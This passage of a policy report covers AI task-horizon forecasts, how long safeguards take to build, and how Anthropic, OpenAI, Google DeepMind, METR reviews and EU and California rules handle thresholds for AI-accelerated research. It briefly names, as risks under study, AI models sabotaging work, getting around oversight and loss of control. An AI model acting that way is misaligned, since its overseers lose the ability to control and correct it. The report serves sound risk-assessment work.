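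The standard was also unfinished when Anthropic switched it on. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are very large, so a low enough limit would give security staff time to notice a theft. In May 2025 this control was still "preliminary", and Anthropic only expected to reach a low enough limit over time. The standard also does not cover attacks by governments that target the company specifically.

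Protection against such attacks takes longer. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* set out a scale of security levels, the highest of which is Security Level 5 (SL5). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* defines SL5 as cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security that can withstand the most capable states. The institute's task force brings together more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data center operators and chip suppliers, to write a standard for it. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart, one of the task force's leaders, said it aimed to make SL5 an option for US AI companies within three years, and ideally sooner. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort. Nobody has built SL5 for an AI company yet, so three years could prove too short. Much of the time goes into constructing facilities,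 buying hardware and training staff, which a company cannot rush once the need is urgent.

For the 160-hour threshold, these build times give very different starting points:

| Build time | Horizon at which to start, doubling every 3.6 months | Horizon at which to start, doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (ASL-3, from the decision) | 90 hours | 116 hours |
| 9 months (the example) | 28 hours | 61 hours |
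| 22 months (ASL-3, from the first post) | 2.3 hours | 15 hours |
| 36 months (the SL5 target) | 9 minutes | 3.3 hours |

On the recent trend, the task horizon doubles ten times in three years, growing by a factor of about a thousand. A company that needed SL5 in place when the horizon reached 160 hours, or one working month, would have had to start building when the best agents could do nine-minute tasks. Few people would have taken a one-month threshold seriously then. For a build this long, a company can't use the trend to choose a starting date, only to see that it is late and roughly by how much.

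Build time also depends on who is building. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes AI companies that do leading research with fewer than 30 people. Someone told Painter, METR's policy director, that meeting the security requirements might mean moving the whole team off other work and onto security. Such a company should either plan for the research it would lose by building quickly or start earlier with a few people.

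### Choosing a readiness date under uncertainty

Because of these errors, the threshold date can only be estimated as a range, but the company still has to pick one date by which to be ready. The middle of the range is the right choice only if being ready a month early is as bad as being ready a month late.

Suppose each month of having the safeguard before it is needed costs $c_e$, each month of needing it without having it costs $c_l$, and $F(R)$ is the chance that agents have reached the threshold by date $R$. Now consider moving the readiness date from $R$ to slightly later. If agents have not reached the threshold by then, which has probability $1-F(R)$, the company saves $c_e$ per month of delay. If they have, it pays an extra $c_l$ per month. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected cost, so the best date is the one at which they are equal:

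$$c_e\,(1-F(R)) = c_l\,F(R) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(R) = \frac{c_e}{c_e+c_l}$$

If lateness costs nine times as much as earliness, the right-hand side is 1/10. The company should be ready by the date at which there is a 10% chance that agents have reached the threshold. (Retailers use the same rule to decide how much stock to order when they don't know the demand.)

To apply it to the example, treat the 2.3-fold error in the horizon as one standard deviation, which is 4.3 months, and do the same with an error of 0.75 months in the doubling time, which is 1.5 months over two doublings. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, here 4.6 months. With a normal distribution around 7.2 months, the rule gives these dates:

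| Cost of a month late, relative to a month early | Percentile | Be ready in |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50th | 7.2 months |
| 3 times | 25th | 4.1 months |
| 9 times | 10th | 1.3 months |
| 19 times | 5th | Already past |

At a ratio of nine to one, the company should be ready by the middle of January 2027, so it should have started its nine-month build in April 2026. Because that date has passed and the expected cost rises with further delay, the company should start immediately. It should also pay to finish sooner. There is about a 65% chance that agents will have reached the threshold nine months from now, so being ready in eight months instead of nine is worth about five times the cost of having the safeguard a month early.

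The choice of trend matters less when being late would do serious harm. If the company puts a quarter of its weight on the 196-day trend, the middle of its range moves from 7.2 months to 8.1, but the 10th percentile moves only from 1.3 months to 1.6. The early end of the range depends mostly on how capable agents already are, so a cautious organization will learn more from better measurements of current agents than from debating the growth rate.

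The same rule can set the level of capability to prepare for by a fixed date. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. An organization that thought being late was four times as bad as being early would have prepared for a horizon of around 40 hours, because it should accept only a one-in-five chance that the actual horizon would be longer than the one it prepared for.

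Estimating the costs is the difficult part. For a filter like Anthropic's, the cost of being early is extra computing and some legitimate requests blocked by mistake. An organization can avoid most of that by building the safeguard early and switching it on later, which lowers $c_e$ and makes the best readiness date even earlier. The cost of being late depends on whether the organization can hold its agents back until the safeguard is ready. If it can, each month of delay costs at most the value of a month's use of those agents. If it can't, the cost is the expected harm from running them without the safeguard.

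The rule also assumes that the harm from being late grows in proportion to the delay. If one incident in the first unprotected week could do most of the damage, the length of the delay hardly matters. The organization would then do better to decide how large a chance of being unprotected it can accept and use the corresponding percentile directly.

### Dates or triggers

An organization can use a dated plan, which starts building on a fixed day, or a trigger, which starts it when agents' task horizon reaches a set level below the threshold, such as the 28 hours in the example. The choice matters most when the organization plans far ahead.

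Suppose the company had made its plan when the best horizon was five hours, five doublings below the threshold, and had assumed a doubling time of 3.6 months. It would have expected agents to reach 160 hours in 18 months, so a plan based on dates would start building after nine months. A plan triggered by a 28-hour horizon would start building at the same time if the assumption were right.

| Actual doubling time | Dated plan | Trigger at 28 hours |
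|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 5.5 months late | 2.8 months late |
| 3.6 months | On time | On time |
| 6.4 months | 14 months early | 7 months early |

The trigger halves the error because the company has to estimate the pace of only the last two and a half doublings instead of all five. Recalculating the date every quarter gives much of the same benefit.

A trigger depends on a measurement, so it can fail in ways that a date does not. In May 2026, METR warned that its task suite was unreliable above 16 hours. Until its next suite came out in November, nobody could have told from its chart whether a 28-hour trigger had been met.

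A single new model can also pass both the trigger and the threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 had a task horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12, an increase of 1.3 doublings. An organization with a threshold of 11 hours and a trigger one doubling below it, at five and a half, would have had no warning. To allow for a jump of that size and a month's delay in publication, the company in the example would need a margin of about four doublings instead of two and a half, which puts the trigger at ten hours.

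When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it explained that its policy required the stronger protections if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. An unclear test result was therefore enough to require the safeguard, as happened with Claude Opus 4, whereas an ordinary trigger does nothing when a test is late or unclear. Such a rule is most useful close to the threshold, where Anthropic found that evaluating a model takes longer. But it works only if the safeguard is nearly finished by then, because a company that has just failed to rule out a danger doesn't have months left to build one.

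Under the policies Painter describes, a developer whose safeguards are not ready halts further development, as a last resort, until they are. Painter says this gives company leaders a reason to hire security staff early, because unfinished security work could one day delay the next model. The threat of a halt works only if people believe the company would carry it out. Some policies make an exception for a developer that thinks others have already made the risk intolerable and that pausing unilaterally would make things worse.

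An organization can combine dates and triggers by splitting the safeguard into parts. Work that takes years, such as secure buildings and hardware, should start on a set date, because a trigger for it would have to go off while agents were still weak. For the nine-month monitoring system, the company could set a starting date and bring it forward if a measured horizon passes the trigger first. It should postpone the date only if new measurements show slower growth, not merely because none have appeared. Steps that take days, such as withdrawing an agent's permissions or switching on a finished filter, can wait for a trigger close to the threshold if somebody has already tested them.

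## How AI companies and their users have turned measurements into decisions

Task horizons have played only a small part in AI companies' published safety decisions. The companies have relied more on staff surveys, combined benchmark scores and their own judgment of how fast their research is moving. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Two weeks earlier, it had warned investors that it might recognize such an acceleration only after it had happened.

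### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. One is having models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling. And the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

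Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give an 81-fold gain. To make that gain in one year while computing power only triples, a company would have to make its algorithms 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. Anthropic warns that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

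The definition doesn't specify a task horizon in hours, and a task-horizon trend alone could not settle the question. On METR's January suite, horizons doubled every 89 days for models released since 2024, more than twice as fast as the 196-day doubling time for the whole period since 2019. But much of the speed-up came when companies expanded reinforcement learning, before AI was doing much of their research. The policy compares new progress with the fastest earlier period, so most of the rapid growth in 2024 and 2025 belongs in the baseline.

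### From a staff survey to a declaration

Anthropic's first decision of 2026 on automated research rested on thinner evidence. In its February risk report, the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

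Anthropic had surveyed only 16 people, which was a serious weakness on its own. Even if 16 randomly chosen people all answer "no" to a question, as many as 17% of their colleagues could still answer "yes" (at 95% confidence). METR also objected that Anthropic's reasoning overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that appeared after the model's release. Nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field, and METR had its own evaluations, probably including the 50% horizon of about 12 hours. An outside measurement therefore supported Anthropic's decision only after the company had made it. METR recommended that Anthropic also report leading indicators, which change early enough to serve as a warning.

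That June, Anthropic did cite task horizons in its public case for concern, an essay on AI systems that help build their successors. The company noted that horizons were doubling about every four months. BestHub's *Anthropic Warns* lists the examples: four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 2026. Anthropic used the trend to argue that progress was fast, but did not tie any safeguard to it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* describes other evidence from the essay. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least-specified coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. In a recurring test where each new model tries to speed up training code, the speedup had grown from about three times to 52 times in less than a year.

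Benzinga (2026) reported that by August, Anthropic believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. The private version of its August risk report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two times.

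METR read both versions and calculated from figures in the private one that a leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one, a difference far too small to measure. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

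Anthropic's position then changed quickly as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the company's stock market filing and the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2:

| Date | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has occurred |
| November 2 | It has missed such an acceleration in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
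| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two positions are compatible because the first is about one released model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go. The policy allows Anthropic to act on expectations, and it has good reason to, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after researchers have built the better models. A company that waits for that evidence loses some of its time to prepare.

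The drawback is that outsiders can't check the expectation behind the declaration, so in a year they will have little basis for judging whether the declaration was early, late or about right. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, say how much acceleration it expected from them, or give a date. It had given METR forecasts of future models' results but did not let METR publish them.

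### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days before the declaration. The company gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements, and data on computing power and staffing. METR worked on these from August 12 to October 29. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. It dated each internal model by the day most employees could start using it, which corrects for the gap between internal use and public release.

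The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brinsa and Lorica give the estimates:

| Basis | Recent pace of progress relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Judgment of most of the METR team, from all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
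| Index, with other assumptions about the difficulty of its tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is more worrying for anyone comparing the result with a threshold of two, because most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

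The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of the baseline period, which would make the later increase look larger and may be why the estimate falls to 1.4 with other companies' models. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with its fastest sustained period of progress. If progress in that period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the estimate would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.6.

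*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration in AI progress. METR was less sure of the actual cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If progress was twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate.

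The interviews show why the causes are hard to separate. One researcher said colleagues had often left ideas untested when the coding would take more than a day, and that AI now let them test many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The estimate that internal models made staff 12 times faster came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described early signs that it soon might.

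The public horizon trend does not show the acceleration seen in Anthropic's index. The latest doubling time is nearly the same as the one from METR's original suite for models released since 2024. If horizons had followed the index, they would be doubling about twice as fast as before. The difference could arise because the horizon chart includes models from all developers and leaves out those that are still internal. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out. METR's recent change of tasks could also hide some acceleration. This is a strong reason for developers to measure their own unreleased models instead of relying on the public chart.

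Ajeya Cotra concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra argued that progress is about twice as fast, that AI is probably most of the reason it is still that fast, and that the policy requires little more than this. Cotra took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers closest to the question leaned toward thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Their view is compatible with Cotra's because Cotra relied on data up to October.

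The published numbers can't show whether progress is just above or just below twice the earlier rate. They make it plausible that progress has reached that threshold, and under Anthropic's policy, expecting to reach it is enough. Cotra's reading was reasonable when it appeared on November 6. Anthropic's declaration four days later didn't confirm it, because Anthropic based its decision on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed.

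Much of the case remains hidden because Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### What follows from crossing the threshold

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training or delay a model, though an earlier version of its policy might have. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under the old rule, the company would stop training a model above a certain level unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because it saw little point in stopping alone while competitors went ahead. In the June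 essay, it said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The policy instead lists work for the company to do. Besides the security projects and the central logs of AI development, it plans to:

- examine Claude's behavior systematically, including by studying the model's internal workings and by attacking its own auditing methods to test them
- make its internal testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs together
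- publish the status and notable findings of this work in risk reports, which at least one outside expert reviews.

Some of this began long before the declaration. In April, Anthropic reported that it had launched the planned security projects, so it did not need to use the threshold to decide when to begin. It had set those goals in a separate public roadmap and graded itself against them. The roadmap is an example of the dated plan that the previous section described for measures that take a long time to build.

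Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It wants developers at this threshold to make a strong argument that not even teams backed by leading states could steal a model and use it to cause a catastrophe. That would probably take security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. It would also require controls on the company's own people, including the chief executive. Anthropic commits to following these recommendations only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

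The declaration has had few visible effects so far. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications and that more reports would follow. 杨's *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (2026) reports from the November 2 filing that Anthropic has no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and that it is considering changing the policy to preserve human control. Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, but the page still listed the July version as current.

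Anthropic's threshold therefore works differently from the one in the lead-time formula. Reaching it starts a review and gives more weight to work already under way, but no safeguard has to be finished by that date. A company that copied the definition without the roadmap would declare that it had reached the threshold without gaining any protection.

### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

OpenAI also ties its strictest safeguards for automated research to a faster pace of progress, but its threshold is much higher. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers, including version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has two main levels for each kind of danger, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development, whether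 or not the company plans to release it.

OpenAI considers a model Critical for self-improvement if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman AI research scientist. The lagging indicator is that new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months.

Critics object that both indicators come too late to be useful. If "several months" means six, OpenAI, moving at five times the 2024 pace, would make two and a half years' worth of progress before the lagging indicator was met. The leading indicator gives little more warning, since an AI system that does research better than the best humans could already be speeding up its own development.

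OpenAI has also not defined either indicator well enough for an outsider to check it. It gives no benchmark for a superhuman research scientist and no method for deciding whether two improvements are equivalent. Even the better-measured parts of AI progress are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates how long better algorithms take to halve the computing power needed for a given result in pretraining, the first stage of training, but its 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Someone measuring that rate could miss a twofold acceleration like Anthropic's but would probably notice a fivefold one. A high threshold is easier to recognize, but safeguards can prevent less by the time a company reaches it.

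Outside testing would help with the vague definitions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes outside evaluations of biological, cyber and deception risks, but none of self-improvement. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than that competitor.

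One proposal is to replace the indicators with a task horizon. OpenAI would halt when the 50% horizon reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. Two working months are about 320 hours, or three doublings above a horizon of 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best agents would reach that horizon in about 11 months.

Such a threshold would be far more concrete than OpenAI's, and an outside group could check whether a model had met it. But nobody has shown that METR's tasks can measure a 320-hour horizon reliably. Agents could also reach a two-month horizon on tasks with a clear right answer well before they can choose worthwhile research questions. A false alarm of this kind would do more harm if it triggered a halt than if it triggered closer review.

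OpenAI already rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so the company's framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release. The Critical threshold depends on whether a model can break into well-defended systems without human help. It doesn't specify a task length, although a horizon measured on cyber tasks could have given some warning that models were approaching it.

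### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. The company identifies each level by working backward from the harm. It has separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. For biological and similar weapons, a model reaches the first level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause severe additional expected harm compared with a world without generative AI.

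These definitions determine what Google has to measure. For Gemini 4 Argon, the company looked at whether AI had sped up AI research from end to end. This measure tracks the harm more closely than a task horizon does, because faster work on one step may not speed up the whole process. But it gives less warning, because a company that watches only the overall result could miss how quickly AI is taking over the individual steps.

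Most other developers in METR's comparison define danger in similar terms. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while the risks are still poorly understood. xAI and Magic, a coding-model company, put much more emphasis on benchmark numbers, so a threshold in hours would fit most easily into policies like theirs.

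The preference for qualitative thresholds makes lead times harder to estimate. A company can't calculate how many doublings separate today's model from one that provides "meaningful" help, the way it could with a numerical threshold. But it could still forecast results on the tests behind the judgment. For example, a developer that counts a model as dangerous when it passes a certain group of cyber tests can plot successive models' success rates on those tests and estimate when a model will pass.

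### Why METR now looks inside companies

METR's work has moved beyond measuring single models. In November 2025, it announced a program to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, and to combine the results into regular assessments of the industry. It planned to draw on capability tests of the most advanced models, extrapolation, real-world effects and information requested from the companies. An early example, completed just before the announcement, was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR has since piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

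One reason for the shift is that models keep improving beyond what the tests can measure. Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Another reason is that a horizon describes only the agent, while the danger inside a company also depends on how many agents it runs, what they can access, and whether anybody would notice if they misbehaved. Two companies with the same model and the same horizon can face very different risks if only one logs and searches everything its agents do. A third reason is that the models that matter most for this danger may never appear on a public chart.

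METR depends on the companies for access, so the terms of that access matter as much as its methods. The approach it set out in October 2026 lets it disclose whether a company redacted a report and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted parts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published the same month, was a lighter review based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing. The November assessment drew on far more internal data, but most of its best evidence was redacted. At least in these two cases, readers could see more of the reasoning in the review that used less internal data.

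Company assessments are also slow. METR normally needs a week or two to measure a model's horizon, but its assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 60% in that time, so such an assessment is partly out of date when it appears. Public horizon measurements remain useful as a quick, comparable signal between assessments, especially for people without inside access to a lab.

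### What the law asks

European rules come closest to requiring a lead time. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, signatories should define measurable tiers for each major risk, based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Under Measure 1.1, they should also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

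A signatory can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and forecasts made with other companies. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The code doesn't prescribe a method, so a developer could use a task-horizon trend for a risk that depends on long tasks, as long as it justified the link between the horizon and the tier. For risks from biological advice, it would need a different kind of forecast.

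This duty could make companies write down the kind of expectation that Anthropic left out of its filing. The public may not see what they write, because signatories give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers thresholds and internal use but does not require a forecast. Its strictest rules apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The framework must also cover the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review their assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and send the state's Office of Emergency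 Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

The three-month schedule is slightly shorter than the recent doubling time for task horizons. A developer that updated its horizon and lead-time estimates for each summary would rarely be more than one doubling out of date. But the law does not require those updates, and a company could meet the reporting duty by describing only current risks.

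### Organizations that only use agents

No published case or survey appears to show an organization that uses AI agents but doesn't develop them setting its review rules or permissions from task-horizon data. The Star reported that company chiefs have changed their strategies because of the horizon chart, but those decisions were about staffing and investment. Neither the European code nor the California law calls for a hospital or a bank to forecast what its agents will be able to do.

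The lack of cases is unsurprising, because a customer can't work out what a benchmark horizon means for its own tasks without measurements that few organizations have made. Many permissions also don't depend on task length. And a customer can wait to see how a model performs before giving it more freedom, which works as long as the customer controls when it upgrades. If a supplier replaces the model behind an existing service, the agent can become more capable without the customer having chosen to upgrade.

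Many users will probably start by surveying their staff, as Anthropic did in February. METR's criticisms of that survey also apply to a bank. If the bank asks 16 employees whether they have stopped reading their agents' work and all of them say no, up to 17% of the workforce may still have stopped. If it asks 100 employees and all say no, that limit falls to about 3%. The bank will learn more by asking employees about their last five jobs than by asking whether they check in general, and it should report missing answers as missing. It can also compare the answers with its logs, which show whether anyone opened the results.

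A company that uses AI, such as a bank, can also use the expectation rule from Anthropic's policy, and apply it more openly than Anthropic did. Before each upgrade, the bank would write down which tasks it expects the new agent to complete without help, at what success rate, and when staff are likely to stop checking the agent's work. If it expects staff to stop checking before a new review system is ready, it can keep the old limits on the agent until that system is in place.

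## How forecasts and safeguard timing have turned out

Most forecasts of task horizons have missed by less than two doublings. Forecasts that extended the long-run trend were too low for the best agents, while those that assumed growth would speed up sharply were too high. There is less evidence about safeguards. In cybersecurity, AI developers restricted their models in time, but the people who repair vulnerable software have fallen behind.

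### A backward test from January 2026

Suppose a company had set a threshold of 40 hours when METR published its enlarged task suite in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 then measured 320 minutes, so the threshold was 7.5 times as long, or 2.9 doublings away. METR gave three doubling times, and the lead-time formula turns them into three very different answers. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, agents would reach 40 hours after:

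- 570 days at the rate since 2019 (one doubling every 196 days), which is June 17, 2027
- 381 days at the rate since 2023 (131 days), which is December 10, 2026
- 259 days at the rate since 2024 (89 days), which is August 10, 2026.

Faisal puts GPT-6 Astra's task horizon at about a working week, which makes it one of the first models near 40 hours. OpenAI released it after GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, and no later than October, when the news agency AFP reported that an engineer had used it to decode a letter from 1809. If it came out at the end of October, the slowest trend's date was 7.5 months too late, the middle trend's was 1.3 months too late, and the fastest trend's was 2.7 months too early. An earlier release would make the first two errors larger and could eliminate the third.

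METR measured the two models on different suites, so part of each error may come from the change in tasks. The previous change of suite raised GPT-5's horizon by about 0.6 doublings. A shift of that size could explain most of the error in either of the faster trends, but only about half in the slowest.

Agents may also have reached 40 hours before anyone could measure it. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's capabilities, but could not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, although it sometimes misread subtle instructions. If it already had a 40-hour horizon, even the fastest trend predicted this two months too late. But METR thought the model's advance was probably roughly on trend, which would mean a horizon of 15 to 25 hours on the two faster trends.

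### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

In January, Cotra forecast a median task horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case the faster recent growth continued. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, which is 0.7 doublings above the median and at the 80th percentile of the forecast.

Cotra abandoned the forecast after seven weeks. Opus 4.6's measured time horizon was about 12 hours, and agents had done some very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. Cotra then guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by December on the kind of software tasks in METR's suite, if anyone could measure a horizon that long. So far, that guess is 1.3 doublings too high, but it could still come true because the year isn't over and newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may have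 longer horizons.

In March, Cotra also doubted that METR could make enough hard tasks to measure agents through the end of the year, and METR's suite did become unreliable in May.

Cotra raised a deeper problem with forecasts this long. An hour of debugging is hard to split among several people, but a month-long software project usually divides into parts that different people can work on at once. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and also divide up larger projects, they might make steady progress on projects of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if it works even for some kinds of software, a safeguard planned for six-month tasks could become necessary soon after agents can reliably do two-week ones.

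### Forecasts of faster growth

Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and the best models might have reached a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. But they fell 1.2 to 1.8 doublings short, with GPT-5's horizon measured at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 3 hours 34 minutes on the later suite. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, about five and a half months later.

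In 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The same post forecasts a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need little original thinking. The 90% horizon on those tasks would be more like hours or days. Results from METR's suite can't settle this forecast because the suite's tasks are less precisely specified.

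The best-known forecast of accelerating growth is AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project. Its horizon curve is superexponential, so each doubling takes less time than the last. A commenter in tdo's thread read the curve as predicting a horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would reach it that year. In November, METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about 30 minutes at the same success rate. The later suite raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. Even with the same increase for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the curve would have been 2.4 doublings too high.

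Another commenter pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The best score then was about 75%. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a November review of that model, gives its score as 77.9%.

The forecast curve was still too high this fall. Naam puts it at 111 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 114 times Google's, which implies a curve value of roughly 17 to 22 hours. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon on METR's tasks was probably about seven hours, so the curve was about one and a half doublings too high. Naam's ratios equal nearly seven doublings, but most of that gap is the difference between benchmark tasks and real work, and the curve was a forecast of benchmark results only.

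Yet Mowshowitz calculates that the doubled pace of AI research METR estimated at Anthropic came several months earlier than in AI 2027's timeline. If both comparisons are right, AI sped up research while agents' horizons were shorter than the scenario assumed, and a developer that had waited for the scenario's horizon before preparing for faster research would have started too late.

Forecasts several years ahead have moved much more than the measurements behind them. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its estimate of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a colleague's moved by a similar amount. The switch to METR's January suite was part of the reason. For a safeguard that takes two years to build, that revision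 could have reduced a comfortable margin to almost none.

### Predicting horizons from other benchmarks

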